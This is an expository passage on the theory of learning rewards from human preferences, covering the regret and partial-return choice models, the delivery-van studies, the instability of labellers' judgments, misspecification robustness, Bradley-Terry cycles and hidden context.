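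$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[G(\xi) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

The first term is what the agent could have earned from the start. The bracket contains what it did earn plus what it can still earn. Regret is the difference, so it is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. People prefer the segment with less regret:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)\big).$$

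Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every cell it crosses. In one clip it drives two cells towards its destination, and in another it drives two cells away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. But in the second clip the van wastes two cells of driving and needs two more to get back, so the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

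In Knox and colleagues' car example, the two models predict opposite preferences. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The first clip's partial return is 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second's is −5, so the partial return model predicts that over 99% of people prefer the first clip. But the first clip's regret is 100, because the car started out safe and can no longer avoid the wall. The second's regret is 0, because a scrape was the best possible outcome.

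When chance affects outcomes, Knox and colleagues define regret to exclude luck. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Regret is the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the steps. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 500. Buying it loses 0.5 on average, so the buyer's regret is 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins. Under the partial return model, people would almost always prefer a clip of someone buying a winning ticket to one of someone walking past the shop. Under the regret model, 62% would prefer the clip of the person walking past.

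The two models agree when both segments start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The starting values then cancel, and no reward remains to be earned at the end. The models therefore differ mainly on segments that start or stop partway through a task, or whose outcomes depend on chance.

### What labels based on regret would reveal

Regret labels would also remove several of the ambiguities covered in the previous section. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels, with or without noise, determine which policies are optimal. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so a segment is optimal exactly when no other is preferred to it. The optimal segments show which actions are optimal in each situation.

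If a gamble either loses 10 or wins a fixed amount, error-free labellers who compare outcomes give the same labels whether the win is 9 or 11. Labellers who judge by regret prefer taking the gamble if the win is 11, even when they watch it lose, and prefer declining it if the win is 9. With regret labels, adding a constant to the reward at every step also no longer always leaves the labels unchanged, because it can change which actions are best.

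All this is a reason to want people to judge by regret. Whether they do is a separate question.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move scores −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. Reaching the destination scores +50, hitting a sheep scores −50, and either one ends the episode. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells.

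Comparing choice models requires knowing the labellers' true reward function, so the researchers taught it to them. They described the rewards as dollars gained and lost by a delivery business, and had the labellers drive its van on small practice maps that each introduced one or two rules. Each labeller then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

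The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They dropped 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 more who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable preferences.

The researchers then measured how well each choice model predicted held-out preferences when given the true rewards. The last column converts each loss (lower is better) into a typical probability.

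| Choice model | Test loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Fitted mix of the two models' ingredients | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret clearly did better than partial return, but neither predicted individual choices well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, which helps distinguish the models but probably makes the gap between them larger than it would be with random clips.

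The fitted mix gives separate weights to the value of the starting situation, the rewards collected and the value of the final situation. Under partial return, only the rewards would count, while under regret all three would count equally, with the starting value subtracted. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People thus gave the van's final situation almost as much weight as the rewards it had collected, but gave its starting situation only about half as much. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the models.

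Knox and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better policies. They split the human labels into batches, learned a reward function from each batch under each model, and computed the best policy for each reward function. With batches of about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. With batches of roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often.

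That comparison included a second round of labels, which the researchers collected solely to help the partial return learner. This round included clips that ended after different numbers of moves, which help to reveal the constant that equal-length clips leave undetermined. With the first round of labels alone, the partial return learner always did worse than a van moving at random, while the regret learner was always near-optimal.

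### What the regret model takes for granted

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where labellers have less expertise. Someone new to chess may see a brilliant queen sacrifice as a blunder and label it as one. A learner that assumes the labeller judges by true regret can't attribute this label to a mistake about chess, so it might wrongly conclude that the labeller values keeping the queen for its own sake.

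The study gives only limited evidence on this point. The regret model did better even though the study's designers made optimal routes hard to find. But they also excluded nearly two-thirds of the people they recruited, mostly for not understanding the game, and those who remained were probably better than average at telling good driving from bad.

Regret is also harder to compute. To score a clip under a candidate reward function, the learner needs to know the best achievable return under that function, which means solving the task again every time the candidate changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by working out in advance what each of 70 policies would encounter on the grid, such as the number of coins and brick cells. They could then quickly calculate each policy's return under any candidate reward function and treat the highest as the best achievable. This works for a reward function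 with six components, but it is much harder to see how to choose such a set of policies for a chatbot.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

RLHF assumes that people judge by partial return. If they judge by regret instead, it is puzzling that RLHF works as well as it does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

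The *optimal advantage* of an action is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the return to expect from that action minus the return to expect from the best one. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other. The regret of a segment is the sum of its steps' advantages with the sign reversed, so under the regret model

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1} A^* - \sum_{\xi_2} A^*\Big).$$

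This has the same form as the partial return formula, with advantages in place of rewards. A learner that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the labels. If the labels come from regret, those numbers are the advantages. The learner therefore estimates the optimal advantage function, which engineers then use as a reward.

If the estimate is exact, this mistake does not change which policies are best. The highest advantage in every situation is zero, so no policy can collect a total above zero, and a policy reaches zero only by always taking a best action. This is true for any discount factor, so it no longer matters that the discount factor cannot be inferred from labels on single steps.

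When each action has only one possible result, the advantage is also a case of potential shaping, the harmless change to a reward function described in the previous section, with $V^*$ as the potential. Ng and his co-authors had described this potential as especially helpful because it puts everything an agent needs to know about the future into the immediate reward. In simulations on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

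However, errors in the estimate can cause serious failures. Suppose our van drives one cell further from its destination and then back. The first move has an advantage of −2 and the second has an advantage of 0, so the round trip loses 2. Now suppose the estimate is too high by 1.5 on every move, an error that comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal. The moves now score −0.5 and 1.5, so the round trip gains 1. A van trained to maximise its total would repeat the round trip forever and never deliver anything.

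An error in the other direction is harmful when the task should go on indefinitely, because an agent that loses points on every loop will try to end the episode.

Neither error would matter if engineers had the van take the highest-scoring action in each cell. Driving towards the destination scores 1.5 and driving away scores −0.5, so the van would still deliver. In the follow-up paper, Knox and colleagues compared this rule with using the same estimate as a reward, in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated regret labels. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better method was the one they had predicted from whether the best loop gained or lost points and whether the best policy should end the episode.

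They also tried two repairs. The first subtracts the highest estimate in each situation from all the estimates there, so that the best action always scores zero. This made the two methods perform identically, but the researchers advise against it because it could ruin the result if people do judge by partial return. The second extends clips past the end of an episode with steps that always earn zero, which gives the learner a fixed point of comparison. This moved the highest estimates closer to zero, but not all the way.

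Even an exact advantage function is a poor substitute for a reward function if the environment changes. The van's advantages might be highest for one road because it leads to a bridge. If the bridge closes, an engineer can still use the true rewards to work out a new best route, but the old advantages remain highest for the road to the bridge.

### Single replies and conversations

Engineers training chatbots usually treat a whole reply as one step. The policy writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but receives a reward only at the end. This was still standard in April 2026, when *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reported that ordinary reward models give nearly meaningless scores partway through a reply. Given only the first half of each of two replies, most of the models tested picked the better one little more often than chance. Training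 models to predict the final score at every token raised accuracy at the halfway point to as much as 89%.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, partial return and regret make the same predictions. The regret of a reply is the reward of the best possible reply minus the reward of this one. The best possible reward is the same for both replies in a comparison, so it cancels. Whether labellers judge by partial return or regret, the learned scores differ only by a constant for each prompt, which has no effect on training. The delivery study therefore gives no reason to distrust reward models for single replies.

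The distinction matters when a reply affects what happens next. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may enter the flat without notice. The chatbot can give a vague general answer worth 1, which ends the conversation, or ask which country the tenant lives in. The question is worth nothing by itself but leads to a precise answer worth 3. If labellers judge only each reply's own worth, 73% will prefer the vague answer. If they judge by regret, the vague answer has a regret of 2, and 88% will prefer the question.

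The sequel points out that engineers trained ChatGPT and similar systems to maximise the score of each reply separately, even though these systems hold conversations. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. That choice is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because it ignores the rest of the conversation, but it is correct if they are advantages, because those already include later consequences. The code would be the same either way, but in the tenant's case it would produce a chatbot that asks the question if labellers looked ahead, and one that gives the vague answer if they didn't.

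Knox and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because it better explains a method that works. But the human evidence for regret comes from people who watched a van move under rules they had just learned. A labeller's situation is very different, because they read one turn of a conversation and have to guess where it will lead.

If engineers instead train a system to maximise its total score over many turns, they face the same problem as in the van example. If people judge by regret and the learned scores are slightly too high everywhere, the system can raise its total score by prolonging the conversation, and if they are too low, by cutting it short. Learning a true reward function from regret labels would avoid this, but nobody has a practical way to compute regret for a language model during training.

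### Changing the labellers to fit the formula

Researchers can also keep the formula and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in three ways, mostly with the same delivery game. They argue that even with a perfect description of how people choose, engineers might prefer different labels, for example because partial return is much easier to learn from.

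The first intervention showed labellers each clip's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. Calculating these values requires already knowing the reward function, so this intervention only shows that people can be influenced. The second taught labellers to calculate one of the two and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question, which in its neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage labellers to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

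The researchers also ran two follow-ups. In one, people learned to judge the van and then labelled clips from a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. In the other, the grid contained tunnels that sent the van to a random place. This randomness let the researchers separate regret from a third quantity, the *change in expected return*, which counts good and bad luck as well as decisions. To encourage people to compare clips by this quantity, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

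| Intervention | Intended standard | People per group | Did choices move towards it? | Did learned policies improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 to 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 42 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
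| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Slightly; could be chance | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | Slightly; could be chance | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | No clear effect | Mixed |

Showing people the quantity and training them had the clearest effects, but the trained groups also saw a question worded to match their training, so the wording may explain part of the training's effect. Rewording the question alone had small effects that were not always the intended ones. In the tunnel game, the question meant to encourage preferences based on change in expected return moved people significantly towards regret instead.

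Training people to judge by partial return made them follow the formula more closely but did not lead to better policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities that remain in partial return labels even when people follow the formula perfectly.

The failure of regret training to carry over to the new game matters most for practice, because real labellers would have to learn a standard on one task and apply it to another whose rewards nobody has written down. People trained to judge by partial return kept doing so in the spaceship game, but the preferences of people trained to calculate regret fitted the regret model no better than those of an untrained group. The researchers suspect fatigue, since calculating regret is laborious and this group reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because the untrained group's preferences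 already fitted the regret model better than the partial-return group's fitted the partial-return model.

The policies learned from the regret group's labels still improved, which is odd if the labels hadn't moved towards regret. The improvement may well be noise, since each group had ten people and the researchers judged improvement by looking at performance curves.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of label on purpose. A learner can infer from outcome-based labels that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from decision-based labels that buying the ticket was a mistake. If the labels are marked by kind, it can learn more from both together than from either alone.

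### Whether this puts words in people's mouths

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their intervention keeps people's underlying reward function the same and changes only how people translate it into a choice. This is their reply to the concern that telling people how to judge defeats the purpose of asking them. A person who wants the van to make money can answer "which clip earned more?" and "which driver made better decisions?" differently without changing what they want.

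This is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers taught every group the same rewards and could check the learned policies against them. It is less convincing where nobody knows the reward function. If engineers ask labellers which of two replies to a grieving user "reflects better decision-making", the labellers might think harder about the consequences of each reply, as intended. They might also start to care more about prudence and less about warmth. That would change the reward itself, and the engineers couldn't detect the change from the labels.

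The reply also assumes that people have a settled reward function before anyone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that people often don't, especially on questions about values. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. Other studies found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they support a treatment more when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

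Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar patterns in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

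These are ratings, but RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Someone who rates the same reply 87 one day and 54 the next may still reliably prefer it to a worse one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons can be more direct, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Their case is strongest for contested questions, such as whether a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive.

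The harm from unstable answers depends on whether they are random. Suppose 60% of labellers hold a real preference and choose the same answer 90% of the time, while the other 40% toss a coin. That answer then wins 74% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.0, although the first group's choices imply 2.2. The learned gap is too small but has the right sign. If people instead respond to the wording or to which answer comes first, more labels will not help, because the reward model will learn the effect as if it were a preference.

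Ghafouri and colleagues report that the instability in PluriHarms was not random in this sense. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also say that nobody yet knows whether removing such raters would produce better reward models. More modestly, they suggest showing labellers a small share of items twice, which adds little work and would at least measure the problem.

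If labels are survey answers, the wording of the question and the instructions are part of the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they knew an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Outsiders can rarely check what question and instructions labelers were given for deployed chatbots. Nathan Lambert (2026), in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that no open model had yet come with fully open human preference data. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a form of both survey design and content moderation. They read OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose views a deployed system reflects.

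## How much harm a wrong model of human choice can do

No formula predicts people's choices exactly, so engineers always fit reward models under an assumption about human choice that is at least slightly wrong. An imperfect formula is acceptable if small errors in it cause only small errors in the learned reward. But if they cause large ones, a reward model could predict choices almost perfectly and still favour the wrong behaviour.

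### Measuring the error

Skalse and Abate describe the assumption as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the behaviour to expect from it. The person's real behaviour comes from another function, $g$. The learner sees $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and looks for a reward function that would explain this behaviour under $f$. The assumption is *$\epsilon$-robust* to the error if every reward function the learner could end up with lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one:

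$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon.$$

The definition also requires that the learner stay within $\epsilon$ when the assumption is correct, and that the person never do anything impossible under $f$.

Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance for $d$, because the raw difference between two sets of rewards is a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the ranking the same, while swapping rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 reverses it even though the numbers barely change. The STARC distance removes differences that cannot affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, then rescales both reward functions to the same size before comparing them. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

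### Which errors are harmless in demonstrations

Skalse and Abate's theorems are about demonstrations, in which the learner watches what someone does, rather than comparisons. The usual assumption for demonstrations is that a person takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks better actions.

A wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm. Someone who is twice as erratic as assumed will seem to care half as much about everything, but halving every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Engineers who need only the best policy can be wrong about much more. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the learner will still find the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour does not tolerate such errors.

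A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose a traveller can go straight to an exit or take a two-step detour, and we add 900 to the reward for the detour's first step and subtract 1,000 from the reward for its second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, so the traveller behaves as before and the learner cannot detect them. With a discount factor of 0.91, they lower the detour's value by 10, which could easily make it the worse route. Scaling up both changes increases this loss, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

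They prove the same for errors about the environment. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to go right, and is equally likely to move right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Its average reward is 1 if each of these moves earns 1, but also if moving right earns −1 and each diagonal move earns 2. If the person steering the robot knows about the slipping and the learner does not, the learner will infer that moving right is good, even if its true reward is −1.

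These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward function is enough to break the guarantee. The detour example needs huge gains and losses that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner favouring simple reward functions might avoid such cases if the true reward is also simple.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also studied demonstrations and came to a more optimistic view. They start with a worst case of their own. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether high or low numbers are rewarding. The learner sees one choice, say 0.9, and infers that the parameter is close to 1. But suppose that when the parameter is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the learner assumes to pick a number in a tiny window around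 0.9. The window is so narrow that this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it makes a parameter near 0 by far the best explanation of the choice.

This construction puts the quirk in exactly the cases the learner observes, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. They prove that the error stays bounded if behaviour is *strongly log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

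For a wrong discount factor, this divergence is at most proportional to the error, but the bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9. By comparison, the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and someone who picks among the five at random is only 1.6.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the role of chance, and the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the error in the learner's model of those people. They also had ten people play the game Lunar Lander. In many attempts, the craft crashed before it had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the learner's model matched how these people played, the better the learner inferred where they were trying to land.

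However, each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so the large, cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's examples could not arise. Hong and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the data determine a unique reward function, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. This assumption explains much of the disagreement, because the discount and environment theorems rely on different reward functions that fit the data equally well.

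Larger errors in the model can do damage. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A short-sighted person might walk to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the distant reward is not much better.

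### From demonstrations to comparisons

The definitions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cover any data that depend on a reward function, including choice rates, so we can check how each result applies to people's comparisons of outputs.

A wrong noise level is harmless if the error is the same everywhere. If labellers are twice as erratic as assumed, all the fitted reward gaps between answers are half as large, and halving the KL penalty makes up for it. But if labellers are more erratic about law than about recipes, the gaps between legal answers shrink relative to the gaps between recipes, and no single penalty strength can correct both.

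A model of human choice can also assume the wrong shape for the noise. Sun and Shen show that Bradley-Terry follows if each labeller misjudges each answer by a random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. An ordinary bell curve gives a different formula, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 96.5% of the time, and Thurstone's formula predicts 97.7%. The difference matters more when one answer almost always wins. Under Bradley-Terry, a 99.9% win rate implies a gap between the two answers' scores 4.2 times as large as an 84% win rate implies, but under Thurstone's formula the gap is only 3.1 times as large.

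Errors about the discount factor and the environment have no effect when labellers compare single replies, because neither appears in the formula. When labellers compare whole courses of behaviour, the detour example still applies, because the labels reveal only each route's total. Comparisons of short clips would reveal the 900 and the 1,000, and comparisons of actual moves would reveal the −1 on the slippery floor. But if labellers judge by regret, their choices depend on what was achievable, so both kinds of error matter again.

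Small errors in the choice rates also matter, especially when the rates are close to 0% or 100%. An error of one percentage point changes the fitted reward gap by 0.04 near 50%, but by 0.7 if the true rate is 99% and the observed rate is 98%. This is why Sun and Shen's analysis favours comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

But errors near 50% can change which answer wins. This is nearly harmless if an even split means that people hardly care, but it would do harm in the earlier example, where only 55% of labellers preferred the complete summary to one that omitted a ruinous clause. If a slight bias towards shorter text moved another 6% of labellers to the incomplete summary, the reward model would prefer it.

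### Separating values from biases

Engineers could correct such a bias if they knew it was one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that engineers can never learn this from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

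Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If a tenant always picks the short summary, she may like short summaries and choose well, like long ones and always choose the opposite, or have no preference and pick the short one by reflex. Watching her in more situations does not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The reflex explanation is close to this minimum because it adds only a few instructions to that description. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also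 adds almost no length, because a program that picks the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider sensible is much more complex than these degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to say how much of each price is bias. People from different cultures disagree about such judgments, and individuals change their minds, so the behaviour itself does not seem to contain the answer. They present this claim as a conjecture, but the impossibility result does not depend on it. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its reversal would be practically as simple, and an AI that acted on the reversed values would do the opposite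 of what the person wants.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program, but they would already have to know the correct explanation.

A modest assumption about people narrows down what they value much more than a preference for simple explanations does. If people pick the better of two answers more often than the worse one, we can rule out the reversed and reflex explanations, and unlimited comparisons determine the order of all the answers. RLHF makes a stronger version of this assumption by fixing in advance the formula for how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone cannot establish them. They point out that people often agree about each other's values and mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions.

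The assumption can still fail for particular kinds of answer. Suppose 73% of labellers choose the longer of two equally informative answers. The labels would be the same whether they value length or mistake it for substance. Engineers who correct for length have decided that this preference is a bias. They could ask labellers whether they value length, but the replies would also be behaviour that needs interpreting. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

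### What Bradley-Terry rules out

Researchers can use labels to test whether choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but not whether a preference is a bias. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each case. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so A must beat C with odds of 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. The formula therefore rules out cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

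When people choose from more than two options, the general formula also requires that the odds between any two options not depend on what else is available. Suppose 73% of tenants prefer a short summary to a long one, and we add a second short summary almost identical to the first. The formula predicts that the long summary's share will fall from 27% to 16%. But tenants who wanted a long summary presumably still want one, so its share should stay close to 27%. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers at once, so the other answers on the screen could have affected how they ranked any two.

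Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that human preferences do form cycles, which happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A tenant might prefer answer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is shorter. It is much less clear how often this happens with chatbot answers, because noise alone produces many apparent cycles. If someone's rewards for three answers are 2, 1 and 0, and they choose by the formula, comparing each pair once will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. Choosing at random will produce one 25% of the time. Under the formula, cycles in the two directions are equally likely, so a real cycle would show up as one direction occurring more often than the other over many repeated comparisons.

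Real labels are noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median rater in PluriHarms scored about a third of their pairs of similar requests at least 15 points apart. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved results on several tasks, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. The improvement is some evidence for that, but consistent data might be easier to learn from even if the cycles reflected real preferences.

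Other work deliberately creates cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took chatbot answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and varied which quality decided each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) did much the same. These datasets can test whether a more flexible model can learn cycles, but they are not evidence that people have cyclic preferences.

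The evidence is stronger for AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every language model tested violated this condition on every dataset by more than sampling noise could explain. None of these works establishes how often one person's preferences among chatbot answers form a real cycle, and pooling many people's labels can create cycles even if no individual's preferences contain one.

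### What the fitted reward does with a cycle

Suppose a labeller picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. If engineers collect the same number of labels for each pair, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. The actual averages, which determine the answers' Borda counts, are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. The fitted rewards are 0.42, 0 and −0.42, respectively.

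| Comparison | Actual choices | Fitted to all three pairs | Fitted without A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% | 31% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The fitted reward predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. If the reference policy gives each answer equally often, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 will produce a policy that gives A about 98% of the time, although the labeller usually prefers C to A.

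The result also depends on which pairs the engineers collect. If they leave out the comparison between A and B, the formula fits the other two pairs perfectly, but the ranking reverses, with B first and A last. If the formula were correct, leaving out a pair would make the estimates less precise but would not change what they converge to.

In a balanced cycle, with every rate at 73%, the reward model gives all three answers the same reward, just as it would if the labeller had chosen by tossing a coin.

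Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, that works without fitting a reward. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the first example, this policy gives C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth of the time each. Randomising like this is reasonable if the cycle is real, but would be odd if the cycle were only noise.

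### Whether the right order is enough

In Sun and Shen's view, a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. They assume that labellers pick the better answer at least half the time, and do so more reliably as the gap between the two answers grows. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's formula both satisfy this assumption, so a learner that needs only the order does not have to know which formula is correct.

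They therefore propose a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict from each answer alone whether it won its comparison. They compared it with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, and found it an effective alternative. Because the classifier estimates how often an answer wins against a random opponent, it would rank the three answers in our cycle in the same order as Bradley-Terry, even though the cycle has no true order for either method to recover.

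If only the order of rewards matters, engineers should also compare answers to different prompts, as Sun and Shen recommend. These answers tend to be further apart in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. In their example, doubling the spread of rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. But KL-penalised training also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and closer pairs are better for estimating those.

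Sun and Shen also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels will usually agree with the true order. But to guarantee that at least 90% of pairs are in the right order, the model would have to agree with more than 99.9% of labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons, so no model could come close to 99.9% agreement on data like theirs.

Such models may still get the order right, but the theorem does not prove that they do. Engineers may not need the whole order. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that an imprecise reward model can still lead to a good policy when the best option is far ahead of the others, because moderate errors in the scores do not change which option comes first.

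## Hidden context and what a reward model learns from mixed judgments

The third premise in the case for RLHF is that the labels express one set of preferences. Real labels come from many people, who may have followed different instructions or made mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. They work out which reward function results from fitting the usual formula to labels affected by it.

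### What the reward model is not told

With hidden context, the value of an answer $a$ becomes $u(a,z)$, where $z$ stands for everything about the judgment that the reward model never sees. Each label comes with its own $z$. Given $z$, the labeller picks the answer with the higher value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. All the variation in the labels therefore comes from $z$, and the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ is

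$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big].$$

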